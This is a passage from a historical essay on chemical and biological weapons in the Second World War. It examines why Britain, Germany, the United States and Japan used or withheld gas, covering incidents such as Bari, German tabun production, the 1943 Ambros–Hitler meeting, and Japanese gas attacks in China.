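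Legro puts more weight on the air force's attachment to its own methods. The Royal Air Force led the opposition and did not want gas to replace explosives and incendiaries in its bombers. Two years earlier, the Chiefs of Staff had made Sir Hugh Dowding, the former head of Fighter Command, cut a call for mustard gas attacks on Germany from an article he was writing. Legro thinks air force culture kept the service from recognizing the poor results of ordinary bombing. He may be right, but a planner with no attachment to bombing could also have rejected gas because of the expected retaliation.

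The recollection of a British officer, Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, supports the simpler explanation. He had helped draft a 1943 study of whether the Allies should start a gas war. He recalled that gas would have added nothing decisive to the bombing of Germany, while German gas on the Normandy beaches could have been decisive. Britain had more to lose than to gain from using gas, even though the Allies were winning.

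### Accidents and false alarms

Several incidents gave one side or the other an excuse to start using gas. If the countries had followed the strict retaliation rule of the simple repeated game, the first incident could have started a gas war in September 1939.

A few days into the German invasion of Poland, Polish troops abandoned a bridge near Jasło and left explosives and cans of mustard gas among the obstacles. German engineers set them off while clearing the bridge. The engineers took no precautions and slept in a crowded tent in their contaminated clothes, and by morning some of them were ill. Berlin announced 14 casualties, and Ochsner recalled that one or two of the men died.

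Ochsner and two others flew to the spot and confirmed that the substance was mustard gas. They concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use, because the gas had no tactical value there and using it would brand Poland as the first to break the rule. They later learned that the cans held a liquid that the Polish army used in gas-defence training. Ochsner called the finding "a great relief to us". Legro thinks the finding owed more to hope than to shrewd analysis, but Ochsner's reasons were sensible.

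Legro also writes that General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. But SIPRI describes German radio broadcasts, and leaflets mailed around the world from Denmark, that accused Britain of supplying the gas. Halder may have stopped one proposal, but the German government still publicized the incident. This weakens the case as an example of a state playing down an incident, though the army did not retaliate.

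The next test came after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in the summer of 1941. German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, one by a bomber, two by artillery and two by armoured vehicles. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but army investigators found too little objective evidence of the attacks. The investigators conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took the matter no further. Legro cites German army papers from that July and August, so the evidence is better than for some other incidents. At about the same time, Soviet forces captured a German manual on gas attacks and accused Germany of preparing one. The German news agency answered that the manual was for training, which the Protocol allowed.

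Both cases fit Legro's prediction that an army hostile to gas will play down incidents. But the German army was also advancing quickly each time, and contaminated ground would have slowed it, so an army that merely wanted to win and had no particular dislike of gas would have made the same choice.

A false alarm over Kassel came closer to causing retaliation, if the story is true. SIPRI repeats a single-source account of the British air raid on the city in October 1943. Fire had killed thousands of people through carbon monoxide poisoning and lack of oxygen, and the strange colours of their bodies made the Germans suspect gas bombs. They began preparing to retaliate and stopped only after doctors had examined the dead.

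On 2 December 1943 German aircraft raided the Italian port of Bari, where the American ship *John Harvey* was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The ship caught fire and exploded. Mustard gas mixed with the oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming, and drifted over the town.

Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, died at Bari, many of them from contaminated water and air. Von Hippel, using a 1947 medical report, counts at least 617 servicemen and merchant seamen with mustard injuries, of whom 83 died, and says that the number of civilian deaths from the gas is unknown. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen* gives 83 military deaths among 628 wounded. Legro's figure of 1,000 is not a reliable count of gas deaths, since it may include many people killed by the bombing itself.

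The Allies censored reports of the mustard gas at Bari. Churchill feared that the Germans would use the reports for propaganda, and Trench Art adds that the Allies feared Germany would expect a chemical attack. The secrecy harmed the victims, because doctors did not know at first what they were treating. When the news leaked, the Allied chiefs of staff prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. Legro contrasts this restraint with Britain's angry response to the bombing of London in 1940. The comparison is a little unfair, since the gas at Bari was American and gave the Allies nothing to avenge.

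The story from Anzio, another Allied beachhead in Italy, is the weakest. A German shell reportedly hit a store of Allied chemical weapons and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Legro and SIPRI both date this to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until 22 January 1944. Legro's only source is a recollection by Lord Ritchie-Calder, a wartime propaganda official, in a book published in 1968. The incident may have happened, but it is poor evidence of how commanders behaved.

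### Germany's last months

In 1943 Hitler asked about using tabun, a new nerve gas, against Soviet forces. By the autumn of 1944 some of his closest associates wanted to use the new gases whatever the consequences. Speer named three of them: propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann, and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation.

Speer wrote that Hitler had always rejected gas warfare but later hinted at a military conference that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Hitler speculated that Britain and the United States would accept this because they also wanted the Soviets stopped. None of the generals spoke up in agreement, and Hitler did not return to the subject. Speer guessed from their silence that they feared the consequences.

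Speer also claimed to have diverted raw materials away from the gas factories and to have warned Hitler that Allied aircraft would destroy unprotected German cities in retaliation. He had good reason to present himself at Nuremberg as the man who prevented a catastrophe. According to SIPRI, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British after the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, but none took place.

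The army, meanwhile, was trying to keep its gas out of the fighting. In February 1945 the high command ordered units to move chemical stocks away from the advancing Allies and gave the stocks priority on scarce transport. It did not want to destroy them, in case a release of gas gave the Allies a pretext to use gas themselves. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres. The high command recommended stopping the transfers and telling the Allies where the depots were. Hitler vetoed the proposal, but neither side used gas.

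It is uncertain whether Hitler ever ordered the use of gas. *Chemical Warfare* (Brown, 1968) suggested that he may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his subordinates did not carry them out. Other writers believe he refused until the end. SIPRI found a good deal of evidence that he authorised gas, but called it inconclusive.

### What restrained each country

The British papers support fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapon's value as the reasons Britain did not use gas. They give little sign that the law alone would have stopped Britain in 1940, when Dill was ready to use any effective means. The law did influence some smaller decisions. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the British military chiefs worried that Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus against soldiers might break the Protocol and lead Germany to retaliate with gas. Eisenhower refused to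 change the plan. The legal worry and the fear of retaliation were nearly the same in this case, because neither side wanted to seem to cross the line the Protocol set.

*United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* describes American gas policy in Europe as a reflection of the coalition that controlled it. An American general who wanted to use gas in the Pacific, for instance, had to consider how Germany might retaliate against Britain or the invasion fleet.

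The best explanation for Germany's restraint changes during the war. Until 1942, gas did not suit the way the army fought. Ochsner wrote that it would have slowed the advance into the Soviet Union and strained a supply system that was already close to failing. Gas also needed central control, while the German army relied on local commanders to decide how to carry out their orders.

Once Germany was on the defensive, gas became more attractive. Ochsner thought it could have made parts of the Normandy coast impassable, at least until the Allies decontaminated them. But by then Germany had lost control of the air, and its civilians were poorly protected. The Allies planned to answer a gas attack on the beaches within 48 hours by sending two forces of 400 bombers, loaded entirely with gas, against German cities. Even without knowing of this plan, the Germans had reason to fear such retaliation.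 Ochsner gave the same reason for not using gas against partisans. He believed it would have saved German lives but given the Allies an excuse to use gas everywhere.

*Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro 2000) gives several causes for German restraint, including unready weapons, early success without gas, a shortage of raw materials and fear of retaliation. It also holds that the army had no qualms about adding gas to its arsenal. This is hard to reconcile with Legro's earlier argument that German military culture was hostile to gas, unless officers were willing to own it but reluctant to use it.

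Hitler's personal aversion is harder to judge. British mustard gas had temporarily blinded him in October 1918, and many German officers assumed that he would never start a gas war. But his government murdered prisoners in gas chambers on an enormous scale, so he had no general objection to killing with gas. *Churchill and Gas Warfare* notes that the Allied armies, unlike the victims in the camps, could retaliate. Hitler's reported hint in 1944 suggests that any aversion to using gas on the battlefield was weakening.

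Brown, drawing mainly on American policy, argued that armies had never accepted gas as a normal weapon because it was technically demanding and disturbed professional soldiers. He thought this mattered more than fear of retaliation. SIPRI largely agreed and applied the argument to the other belligerents. Before 1939, most of them trained their troops to survive gas, but few senior officers pressed for the means to use it. By the time a commander might have wanted to use gas, the necessary shells, suits and training were missing.

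It is difficult to confirm from decision records whether military habits helped prevent the use of gas. The records show when a minister rejected a proposal, but not when a general never thought of asking for gas. The surviving papers therefore contain more evidence of deterrence, which officials discussed openly, than of habits they took for granted. In one of the few direct comments on those habits, a civilian expert in the German gas programme wrote after the war that most German generals did not understand chemical warfare and had not tried to.

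## Production and intelligence records: German nerve agents and Allied stockpiles

German chemists kept working on gas weapons even though German generals neglected them, and by the middle of the war Germany was making nerve agents, a new class of weapon far deadlier than anything armies had used in 1918. A nerve agent blocks an enzyme that normally stops the signals from nerves to muscles and glands. The signals continue unchecked, and the victim sweats, vomits, convulses and finally stops breathing. According to McGill University, a person who inhales the gas dies within minutes, while the liquid can take up to 18 hours to act.

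Factory output and captured stocks show what a country could have done with gas, and intelligence reports show what it believed about its enemies. These records can't show why a leader held back, but historians can use them to check the beliefs behind a decision, and at least one German belief about Allied gas was false.

### Tabun and sarin

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he found tabun, the first German nerve agent. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment dates the discovery to 23 December 1936. OUPblog describes a demonstration for the army at which tabun killed an animal within 15 minutes, compared with hours for phosgene and mustard gas. Tabun was also almost odourless and could kill through the skin. The army gave Schrader a new laboratory, and in December 1938 he found sarin, which von Hippel describes as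 ten times as toxic as tabun. Its name combines letters from the names of four men who developed it, including Otto Ambros, the I.G. Farben director who later advised Hitler on gas.

I.G. Farben's patent on tabun stayed secret until after the war. In September 1939 the company decided to build a factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia, and the army paid for it. The history blog Weapons and Warfare describes a complex more than a mile and a half long, with 3,000 workers. The factory began producing tabun in 1942, partly with forced labour from a concentration camp. Sarin never reached full-scale production.

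Germany had already evaded one limit on possession. The Treaty of Versailles, imposed by the Allies in 1919, barred it from making or importing poison gas. According to SIPRI, the German and Soviet armies nevertheless ran joint gas trials at Shikhani, in the Volga region, from 1928 until the Germans left in 1933. Participants who told outsiders about the project risked the death penalty. Soviet scientists told SIPRI that the published accounts did not "correspond to facts". The Germans still believed the treaty had left them years behind their enemies, and they tried to make up in quantity what they thought their weapons lacked in quality.

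### How much gas each side had

Estimates of the German tabun stock differ partly because some give the weight of the gas and others the weight of filled munitions. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* mentions 7,000 tons of shells and bombs filled with tabun, while Weapons and Warfare estimates that the Allies found 12,000 tons of tabun at the war's end. SIPRI records that Britain dumped 13,000 tons of captured tabun bombs at sea in 1955–56. A filled bomb weighs several times as much as the gas inside it, so those bombs may have held only about 4,000 tons of tabun. Germany's total stock of the gas was probably between several thousand and 12,000 tons.

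Figures for all types of gas have the same problem. Those below come from SIPRI.

| Country | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 2,500 tons in May 1942, and 135,000 tons by the end of the war | Gas |
| Britain | About 35,000 tons made during the war | Gas, estimated from weapons dumped at sea afterwards |
| Germany | About 178,000 tons in American and British hands after the war | Filled weapons |
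| Soviet Union | At least 8,000 tons a month | Gas output, as the Germans estimated it during the war |

SIPRI worked out the British total by treating 108,000 tons of weapons as about 35,000 tons of gas. At the same ratio, the German weapons would have held about 58,000 tons, not counting anything the French or Soviet armies captured. Von Hippel gives a German output of 12,000 tons a month, including incendiaries. At that rate, Germany would have filled all those weapons in about five months, so the output figure is probably too high or describes a short peak.

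Whether these amounts were large depends on how much gas a war would use. For the planned invasion of Japan in 1945, American staff wanted enough weapons to retaliate for sixty days, containing 10,000 to 15,000 tons of gas. They estimated that starting a gas war would take four times as much. A German estimate was that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would last for about five months of retaliation. A country could therefore have a very large stock and still have only enough to retaliate. SIPRI judged that no power had enough to start a gas war before 1941 or 1942, except as a last resort.

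Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, part of the US Army's official history, write that the United States could not have carried out the swift retaliation Roosevelt threatened in 1942 at the time. From the autumn of 1943 the Americans had enough gas bombs in Europe for 14 days, and planned to bring in more by air and fast ship. If the threat deterred Germany, it did so because the Germans did not know how limited American supplies were. Kleber and Birdsell conclude that Germany overestimated what the Allies could do with gas.

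### The meeting of 15 May 1943

After the war, Ambros described his meeting with Hitler when an American court at Nuremberg tried the directors of I.G. Farben. Questioned by his own lawyer, according to the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he said the Armament Ministry had summoned him by telegram and flown him to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Speer was there with representatives of the General Staff and of industry. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour.

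Speer and an official named Schieber reported on the military situation. Ambros then presented a table comparing the General Staff's gas requirements with production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed because Germany had met less than half of the requirement for most types. He asked what the other side was doing. Ambros answered that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could probably make more of the gas than Germany.

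Hitler replied that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros told him: "I have justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad." He said a publication had mentioned tabun as early as 1902 and that both gases appeared in patents. He argued that if Germany used them, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

Ambros also testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, although people around him did. The meeting discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production, but the army withdrew the plan a few months later. In August 1944 the advocates of gas approached Ambros again through Speer, and he gave the same advice.

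### What the Allies knew

The Allies did not have tabun, and did not know that Germany had it. Kleber and Birdsell report that American and British intelligence heard rumours of a new German gas. But nobody guessed what it was or how toxic until Allied troops captured filled weapons at the end of the war.

British officials had missed a better clue. *Weapons of Fear*, a Wilson Quarterly review of Jonathan Tucker's history of nerve agents, describes a detailed report that British army intelligence sent home from North Africa. It covered the interrogation of a German officer who had first-hand knowledge of the gas programme. London took no action, although British chemists were working on a weaker nerve agent of their own, DFP.

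The Allies also overestimated some dangers. Their intelligence services reported German gas stocks in France before the Normandy landings, but the armies found none until they reached Germany. *Gas Warfare* (1943), a March article in the US War Department's *Intelligence Bulletin*, told American soldiers that the Germans were well prepared for gas warfare and left little doubt about their willingness to wage it.

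### Whether Ambros lied

Dinan (2015), an American chemistry professor, thinks Ambros may have deliberately misled Hitler. A search of the chemical literature from 1896 to 1911 found no mention of tabun, and as a director of the company Ambros must have known that its patent was secret. According to HistoryNet, Dinan also suspects that Speer, who opposed using gas, brought Ambros to the meeting so that they could talk Hitler out of it. Dinan concedes that nobody can be certain whether Ambros believed what he said.

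The search shows that Ambros was wrong about 1902, but he may have been confusing tabun with a related compound. The patent's secrecy is better evidence that he lied, but it would not have stopped foreign chemists from finding tabun themselves, as British work on DFP suggests. According to SIPRI, other Germans also wrongly felt sure that the Soviet Union had nerve gas, because chemists at Kazan had long studied the same family of compounds. Kleber and Birdsell also write that the Germans apparently believed the Allies had discovered new gases of their own.

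Ambros's behaviour at the trial also counts against Dinan's theory. If he had deceived Hitler to prevent a gas war, he had good reason to tell the judges, and by then no German official could have punished him. Instead, he agreed with his lawyer that his advice had been objective. Perhaps he feared that the judges would not trust a witness who admitted lying to Hitler. Still, his advice was more likely an honest mistake or a confident guess.

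Ambros may also have embellished the story. He was on trial for his part in the work of I.G. Farben, which was responsible for about 90 per cent of Germany's planned gas capacity by December 1942, and he gained from appearing as the expert who had argued against gas. One of the judges, Paul Hebert, wrote in a separate opinion that Ambros "may be credited" with helping to dissuade Hitler, but the court sentenced him to eight years in prison for the company's use of slave labour. Speer's memoirs also describe Ambros warning Hitler about Allied production. But Speer published them long after the trial, and he too had presented himself as an opponent of gas.

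The account of the exchange about a monopoly therefore rests mainly on Ambros's word, with some support from another witness with a stake in the matter. There is other evidence that Germans more widely believed the Allies had nerve gas, and it would stand even if Ambros's story proved false.

Dinan also writes that Hitler never again seriously considered using tabun after hearing Ambros. That is hard to reconcile with Speer's account of Hitler suggesting in 1944 that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Even in Ambros's version, Hitler had other reasons to hesitate, since Germany was short of gas and the Allies could make more mustard gas than Germany could.

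### British anthrax

Britain also made biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol allowed, and kept them for retaliation. From 1940 a team at Porton Down, the British chemical warfare station, worked on anthrax, a bacterial disease that kills livestock and people. The team tested anthrax on sheep on Gruinard Island, off the Scottish coast, and the British government did not declare the island safe until 1990.

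By the spring of 1943 Britain had made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax. If Germany started biological warfare, bombers could drop the cakes over German pastures to kill cattle. Britain also ordered anthrax bombs from the United States in 1944, but the war ended before the American factory could supply them. The planners who advised Churchill against using gas in July 1944 thought a sustained anthrax attack would be impossible before the middle of 1945.

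Britain kept the cakes secret, so they could not deter Germany from attacking first and could only have helped Britain retaliate. Tabun could not deter the Allies either, because they did not know it existed. There was also little German biological warfare to deter. Hitler had forbidden preparations for a biological attack, and SIPRI found that concerted German experiments apparently did not begin until 1943.

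### Would better intelligence have strengthened restraint?

The Geneva Protocol did not require countries to disclose how much gas they had, so governments had to guess, and some of the guesses helped to prevent gas warfare. If Hitler believed Ambros, he thought the Allies could retaliate with tabun of their own.

The repeated game gives a rough idea of how much such a belief could matter. Let T be the score for using gas without an answer and P the score when both sides use it. Mutual restraint scores 3, as before. Restraint lasts if the chance of another month of war is at least

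(T − 3) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose Germany expected a score of 9 from using tabun. If it expected only weak retaliation, with P at 1, the chance would have to be at least 0.75 to sustain restraint. Fear of Allied nerve gas might lower P to −5 and the required chance to 0.43, so the false belief that the Allies had nerve gas would make restraint much easier to sustain. But suppose Germany already expected Allied bombers to drop mustard gas and phosgene on its cities, so that P was −5 without nerve gas. Adding nerve gas might then lower P to −7, and the required chance would fall only from 0.43 to 0.38.

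The second case seems closer to Germany in May 1943, when British bombers were already destroying the cities of the Ruhr. HistoryNet is right that the Allies could not have answered tabun with a nerve agent, but they could have used other gases. Better German intelligence would probably have weakened restraint, though perhaps not enough to end it. Such intelligence might have mattered more in 1942, before the Americans could carry out Roosevelt's threat.

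Better Allied intelligence about the German nerve agent tabun might have either strengthened or weakened restraint. When Churchill asked about gassing German cities in 1944, his planners warned of devastating retaliation without knowing about tabun. That knowledge would have strengthened their case. But it might also have led to a rush to copy tabun, or to an attack on the plant at Dyhernfurth that Germany could have taken for the start of a gas war.

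Accurate intelligence that Germany did not plan to use gas could have led the Allies to prepare less, which could have changed Germany's plans. Kleber and Birdsell think the Allies could have abandoned much of their preparation for gas warfare if they had known what Germany and Japan intended, but that Germany might have used gas against a less prepared enemy. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops in the Normandy landings, believed that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive.

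Ambros had predicted that other countries would copy German nerve agents, and after the war they did. The Soviet army captured Dyhernfurth almost intact. The Wilson Quarterly describes the chemical arms race that followed and lasted throughout the Cold War.

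## Interrogations and field reports: Japanese chemical and biological warfare in China

Armies in Europe kept their gas in storage, but Japan used gas in China from 1937 to 1945. Walter Grunden's *No Retaliation in Kind* (2017) cites up to 2,091 alleged attacks and casualty estimates from 36,968 to 80,000. The Japanese government had its military records burned when it surrendered in August 1945, so historians rely on wartime field reports, the few surviving Japanese documents, and the interrogations of generals who feared trial.

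### From tear gas to blister gas

In 1929 the Japanese army opened a secret gas factory on Ōkunoshima, an island near Hiroshima. *Ōkunoshima and Japan's Chemical Arsenal* (Doglia, 2018) puts Japan's total output at about a twentieth of America's. Japan's first recorded use of gas was in 1930, when its garrison in Taiwan bombed rebels with phosgene, mustard gas and prussic acid without Tokyo's approval. In 1932 the Army Ministry authorised riot-control gases in Manchuria. When full-scale war with China began in July 1937, the ministry still forbade lethal gas because it feared foreign reactions.

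Chinese forces reported the first gas attack within two weeks. According to Wakabayashi's *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, many Japanese field commanders at first thought gas demeaning and feared that troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, hard Chinese resistance had overcome these doubts. On 13 May 1939, Imperial Headquarters directed units to use "special material yellow" and study its value in operations. The code name referred to mustard gas or lewisite, both blister agents.

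The historian Seiya Matsuno later found a Japanese battle report on fighting in Shanxi province that July, with copies of orders to fire gas. The report describes blister gas and sneezing gas, according to The Japan Times (2019). The order and the battle report are consistent, and neither depends on Chinese witnesses or memory. The army's ban on lethal gas had lasted at most 22 months.

### Why the counts differ

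| Attacks | Casualties | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 876 | Not given | Chinese announcement covering July 1937 to autumn 1941 |
| 886 | Not given | American summary of information on Japanese gas |
| 1,312 | 36,968 | Chinese Nationalist government, 1946 |
| 2,091 | About 80,000 | Chi Hsüeh-jen, a Chinese military researcher, 1991 |

The count of 886 is so close to the figure China announced in 1941 that it probably covers only about the first half of the war. American intelligence officers wrote at the time that they could not check the Chinese figure.

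The Nationalist count of 1946 covers the whole war but comes almost entirely from battles fought by regular troops. Chi added army telegrams, accounts by Japanese prisoners and attacks on Communist guerrillas, as Wakabayashi explains in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. In the guerrilla war, Chi counts 423 attacks and 33,000 casualties, many of them civilians. This is about 78 casualties per attack, compared with 28 for regular troops.

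Both Chinese governments had reasons to want a high figure. Chi's book appeared while China was pressing Japan to remove abandoned gas shells, though the Japanese historian Awaya Kentarō found that it agreed with Japanese army documents on many points. The number of attacks is also a poor guide to the amount of gas used, because the totals mix very different events. In one action a Japanese battalion drove off an attack with about five smoke candles, while at Ichang in 1941 the army fired more than 1,000 gas shells.

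### Field reports and the battle of Ichang

Medical examinations did not always establish what had injured the victims. In the autumn of 1937 an American attaché took two naval doctors, one of them British, to see suspected mustard gas cases from Shanghai. They saw the patients ten days after the alleged attack, and the British doctor said "it might have been scabies". In July 1938 another British doctor, H. Talbot, examined 19 Chinese soldiers at Nanchang and blamed mustard gas. The American officer with him thought chlorine might have caused some of the cases, and a chemical warfare officer in Washington who read the report thought the gas was lewisite.

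Captured documents could also be misread. In 1938 China gave the League of Nations Japanese orders to use "green gas", which its translators took to be chlorine. Colonel Joseph Stilwell, the American military attaché, doubted that Japan had used chlorine. He was probably right, because green means tear gas in Doglia's list of Japanese colour codes.

The evidence for Ichang, on the Yangtze, is much better. In October 1941 Chinese troops broke through the Japanese strongpoints around the city, and the Japanese responded with gas shells and more than 300 gas bombs. The American attaché at first called the reports vague and unreliable. He got more evidence after Jack Belden, an American reporter, visited the front and interviewed soldiers and Red Cross doctors. A Chinese spokesman announced 1,350 gas casualties, including 750 deaths. Grunden gives 1,600 casualties and 600 deaths, and reports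 that an American chemical officer later confirmed the use of mustard gas and tear gas. Japanese army papers support the claim that gas saved the Japanese from defeat there.

### What the generals told their interrogators

In April 1946 Lieutenant Colonel John Beebe of the US Chemical Warfare Service questioned three Japanese generals in Tokyo. Tojo Hideki, the former prime minister and war minister, said he "absolutely forbade" gas that caused serious casualties. When Beebe pressed him, he admitted approving tear and sneezing gas. Beebe asked how that fitted with Japan's treaty obligations. Tojo replied that police all over the world used such gases, and added, "How about the atom bomb?"

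Kawabe Masakazu, a former chief of staff in central China, had earlier denied knowing of any chemical weapons there. He now made an exception for "special smoke", the army's name for its tear and sneezing gases, and said he thought treaties did not cover it. When asked about an operation that had used 6,000 or 7,000 smoke candles, he said he did not remember.

Hata Shunroku, who had commanded the armies in China, was more open. He defined poison gas as gas that kills or permanently disables. By that definition tear and sneezing gas did not count, and his troops could use them at any time. He said these gases had achieved "very good results", because most Chinese soldiers had no masks and fled.

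Beebe had a Japanese army manual of April 1939 that undermined this distinction. The Office of the Chief Chemical Officer at General MacArthur's headquarters printed a translation in its *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946). The manual describes Chinese soldiers who bled from the nose and mouth and died of asphyxiation after exposure to special smoke. Near Hui-Chow in October 1938, Japanese soldiers climbed onto pillboxes, dropped smoke candles through the ventilators and blocked the openings with mud. Outdoors, the gas mainly made soldiers helpless long enough for infantry to kill them or take their position. At one hilltop, 95 candles enabled a Japanese company to capture its objective in half an hour with three men wounded.

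The generals' legal argument was also weak. Japan was a party to the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles, but its troops fired special smoke shells from mortars, including 80 in under three minutes during one river crossing.

Chi could identify the gas in 671 attacks, and only 125 of them involved mustard gas or another lethal agent. An army that banned only "poison gas", as Hata defined it, could therefore have made most of these attacks without breaking its own rule. This supports Schelling's argument for a total ban. The limit on lethal gas was also hard to keep once troops had shells, trained gas units and a habit of using them.

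The interrogations are most credible where they went against the speaker's interest, as when Hata said that his troops could use sneezing gas whenever they liked. The denials of lethal gas are weak evidence, because even a guilty general would have made them and the directive of May 1939 contradicts them. American investigators nevertheless considered Tojo "generally reliable" and relied on him for much of their account of Japanese policy in the Pacific.

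### China and the Pacific

When Japan attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941, the army ordered its commanders not to use gas against them. Most of the officers the Americans questioned said using gas against the Western powers would have needed the emperor's personal decision, because they could retaliate against Japan itself. The chief of the Army General Staff could authorise gas in China on his own.

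Breaches in the Pacific were few and small. Doglia mentions the use of tear gas against British troops in February 1942, and American reports describe toxic smoke on Guadalcanal on two days in January 1943. Grunden thinks the Guadalcanal incidents were probably the acts of a few desperate men. The United States did not retaliate.

On 5 June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that if Japan went on using gas against China or any other ally, "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out" (Roosevelt, *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*). American gas stocks in the Pacific were then too small to back up the threat. The next month the Chinese ambassador in London, Wellington Koo, submitted a detailed account of Japanese gas attacks to the Pacific War Council, which ignored it.

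The warning did not protect China, where Grunden finds that Japanese use of vomiting and blister gases increased during 1942 and 1943. The newspaper dispatch *Jap. Gas Equipment* reports that in December 1943 Chinese officers in Hunan showed British, American and Soviet observers gas canisters and shells captured in recent fighting. The United States still did not retaliate.

Threats worked better where American forces were directly involved. Tojo told Beebe that Roosevelt's warning had strengthened his existing view that using gas would be disastrous for Japan, given America's industrial capacity. This answer made Tojo look responsible and Beebe's service look useful, but the army's actions in 1944 support it. According to Tojo, the General Staff wanted to use gas against the Americans, especially in the Mariana Islands, and he forbade it. On 15 July the General Staff banned the use of chemical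 shells. The army recalled gas munitions from front-line troops to rear depots, and the gas factories switched to other work.

Japan ordered the recall partly because its commanders feared that a desperate Germany would use gas and that the Allies would then retaliate against Japan as well. They also worried that an isolated Japanese unit might fire gas without orders and provoke the same retaliation. According to the American report, they were even prepared to overlook small Allied gas attacks. The ban did not fully extend to China. Hata and Tojo said the policy on tear and sneezing gas remained in force there until at least late 1944.

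Fear of retaliation is the best explanation for the difference between China and the Pacific, but not the only one. Gas suited attacks across open country against men without masks, and in the Pacific the Japanese were mostly defending small islands against well-equipped troops. Price and Tannenwald's argument about "uncivilised" enemies could also apply, although in China both the attackers and the victims were Asian. The law explains little of the difference, because the Protocol did not bind Japan in either theatre.

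Japan also left gas out of its 1945 plans to defend the home islands. Its officers considered gassing the landing beaches but rejected the idea because their stocks were small, they needed their remaining aircraft for suicide attacks, and American bombing had shown that they could not protect their cities. Japan had only four public gas shelters. The officers' decision counts against the idea that leaders facing defeat stop caring about retaliation, at least when they still have cities to lose.

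### Why the United States did not use gas in 1945

By then Japan's attacks on China had given the United States a legal excuse to use gas, which American forces could have presented as retaliation.

General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use gas against Japanese positions after the heavy casualties at Tarawa in November 1943. His superiors refused, partly because they feared that gas warfare would spread to Europe. That danger ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, then proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan. According to the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, whom Grunden cites, the proposal failed on "moral and policy grounds".

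Grunden gives most weight to Roosevelt's moral abhorrence of gas. That abhorrence may explain the refusals of 1943 and 1944, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, before Marshall's proposal. His public pledge never to use gas first still stood and was probably part of the "policy grounds". Moon adds that gas had limited military advantages and that American preparations in the Pacific always lagged behind policy. Tests, however, suggested that mustard gas would work well in humid jungle and that gas combined with other weapons might clear caves.

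Fear of Japanese retaliation cannot have mattered much by the summer of 1945. The American refusal to use gas is therefore better evidence for a taboo than Allied restraint in Europe, especially as the United States was burning Japanese cities at the time. But the refusal was tested for only about three months. Stocks for the invasion were still building up, and Japan surrendered after the atomic bombings, before the landings planned for November. We can't know whether the refusal would have survived heavy losses on the beaches.

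### Germ warfare

The Japanese army also attacked Chinese towns with disease. Unit 731, under the army doctor Ishii Shirō, had its headquarters near Harbin in Manchuria and experimented on prisoners. Related units worked in Nanjing, Guangzhou and Singapore.

China told its allies in 1942 that Japan had attacked four cities with plague and killed hundreds of people. British and American experts did not believe it. Ishii had designed the attacks to look like natural outbreaks, which made them very hard to prove. When an American prosecutor, David Sutton, investigated in the spring of 1946, he found doctors who had reported the plague outbreaks but none who had seen the aircraft. Japan faced no retaliation in kind from China, and secrecy also lowered the risk of other penalties.

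Estimates of the dead vary enormously. Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military's cover-up* (2026) gives more than 300,000, citing China's state news agency, Xinhua, but does not explain the figure. The hundreds of deaths reported in 1942 cover only the early plague attacks, and Japan made further germ attacks in central China that year. The total was certainly higher, but a news report is not enough to support the larger figure. The article also says Unit 731's experiments had at least 3,000 victims.

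### The League of Nations and the Tokyo trial

Japan left the League in 1933. China first complained to the League about gas in October 1937. In May 1938 the League Council condemned Japan's use of gas, and that September it called for an investigation, but member states did nothing to enforce either resolution. Doglia suggests that the League's feeble response to Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia may have encouraged Japan to use lethal agents.

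The Chinese tried again at the international tribunal in Tokyo, which began trying Japan's leaders in May 1946. An American prosecutor, Colonel Thomas Morrow, had collected affidavits from Chinese officers, medical evidence and figures for 1,312 gas attacks. His draft brief listed 26,968 people injured, of whom 2,086 died. The number injured differs from the usual Nationalist total by exactly 10,000, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The draft of 13 May accused Japan of the "outlawed use of poison gas".

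A revised brief of 24 May left out the witnesses and nearly all the evidence. It argued that Japan had used gas only in emergencies and mostly in milder forms, and that gas had caused a small share of Chinese casualties. It also repeated the generals' points about American police and the atomic bomb. Beebe's interrogations had become a reason to drop the charge, although the 15 May report he helped write included the manual describing deaths from special smoke.

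The Chemical Warfare Service wanted to keep developing its own weapons, and a conviction for gas warfare would have made that harder. According to Wakabayashi, Morrow presented evidence on gas over two days in August. He then suddenly returned to the United States, Wakabayashi writes, and the issue disappeared from the trial. American officials also gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for their research data. The tribunal sentenced Tojo to hang for other crimes, but it convicted nobody of using gas or germs.

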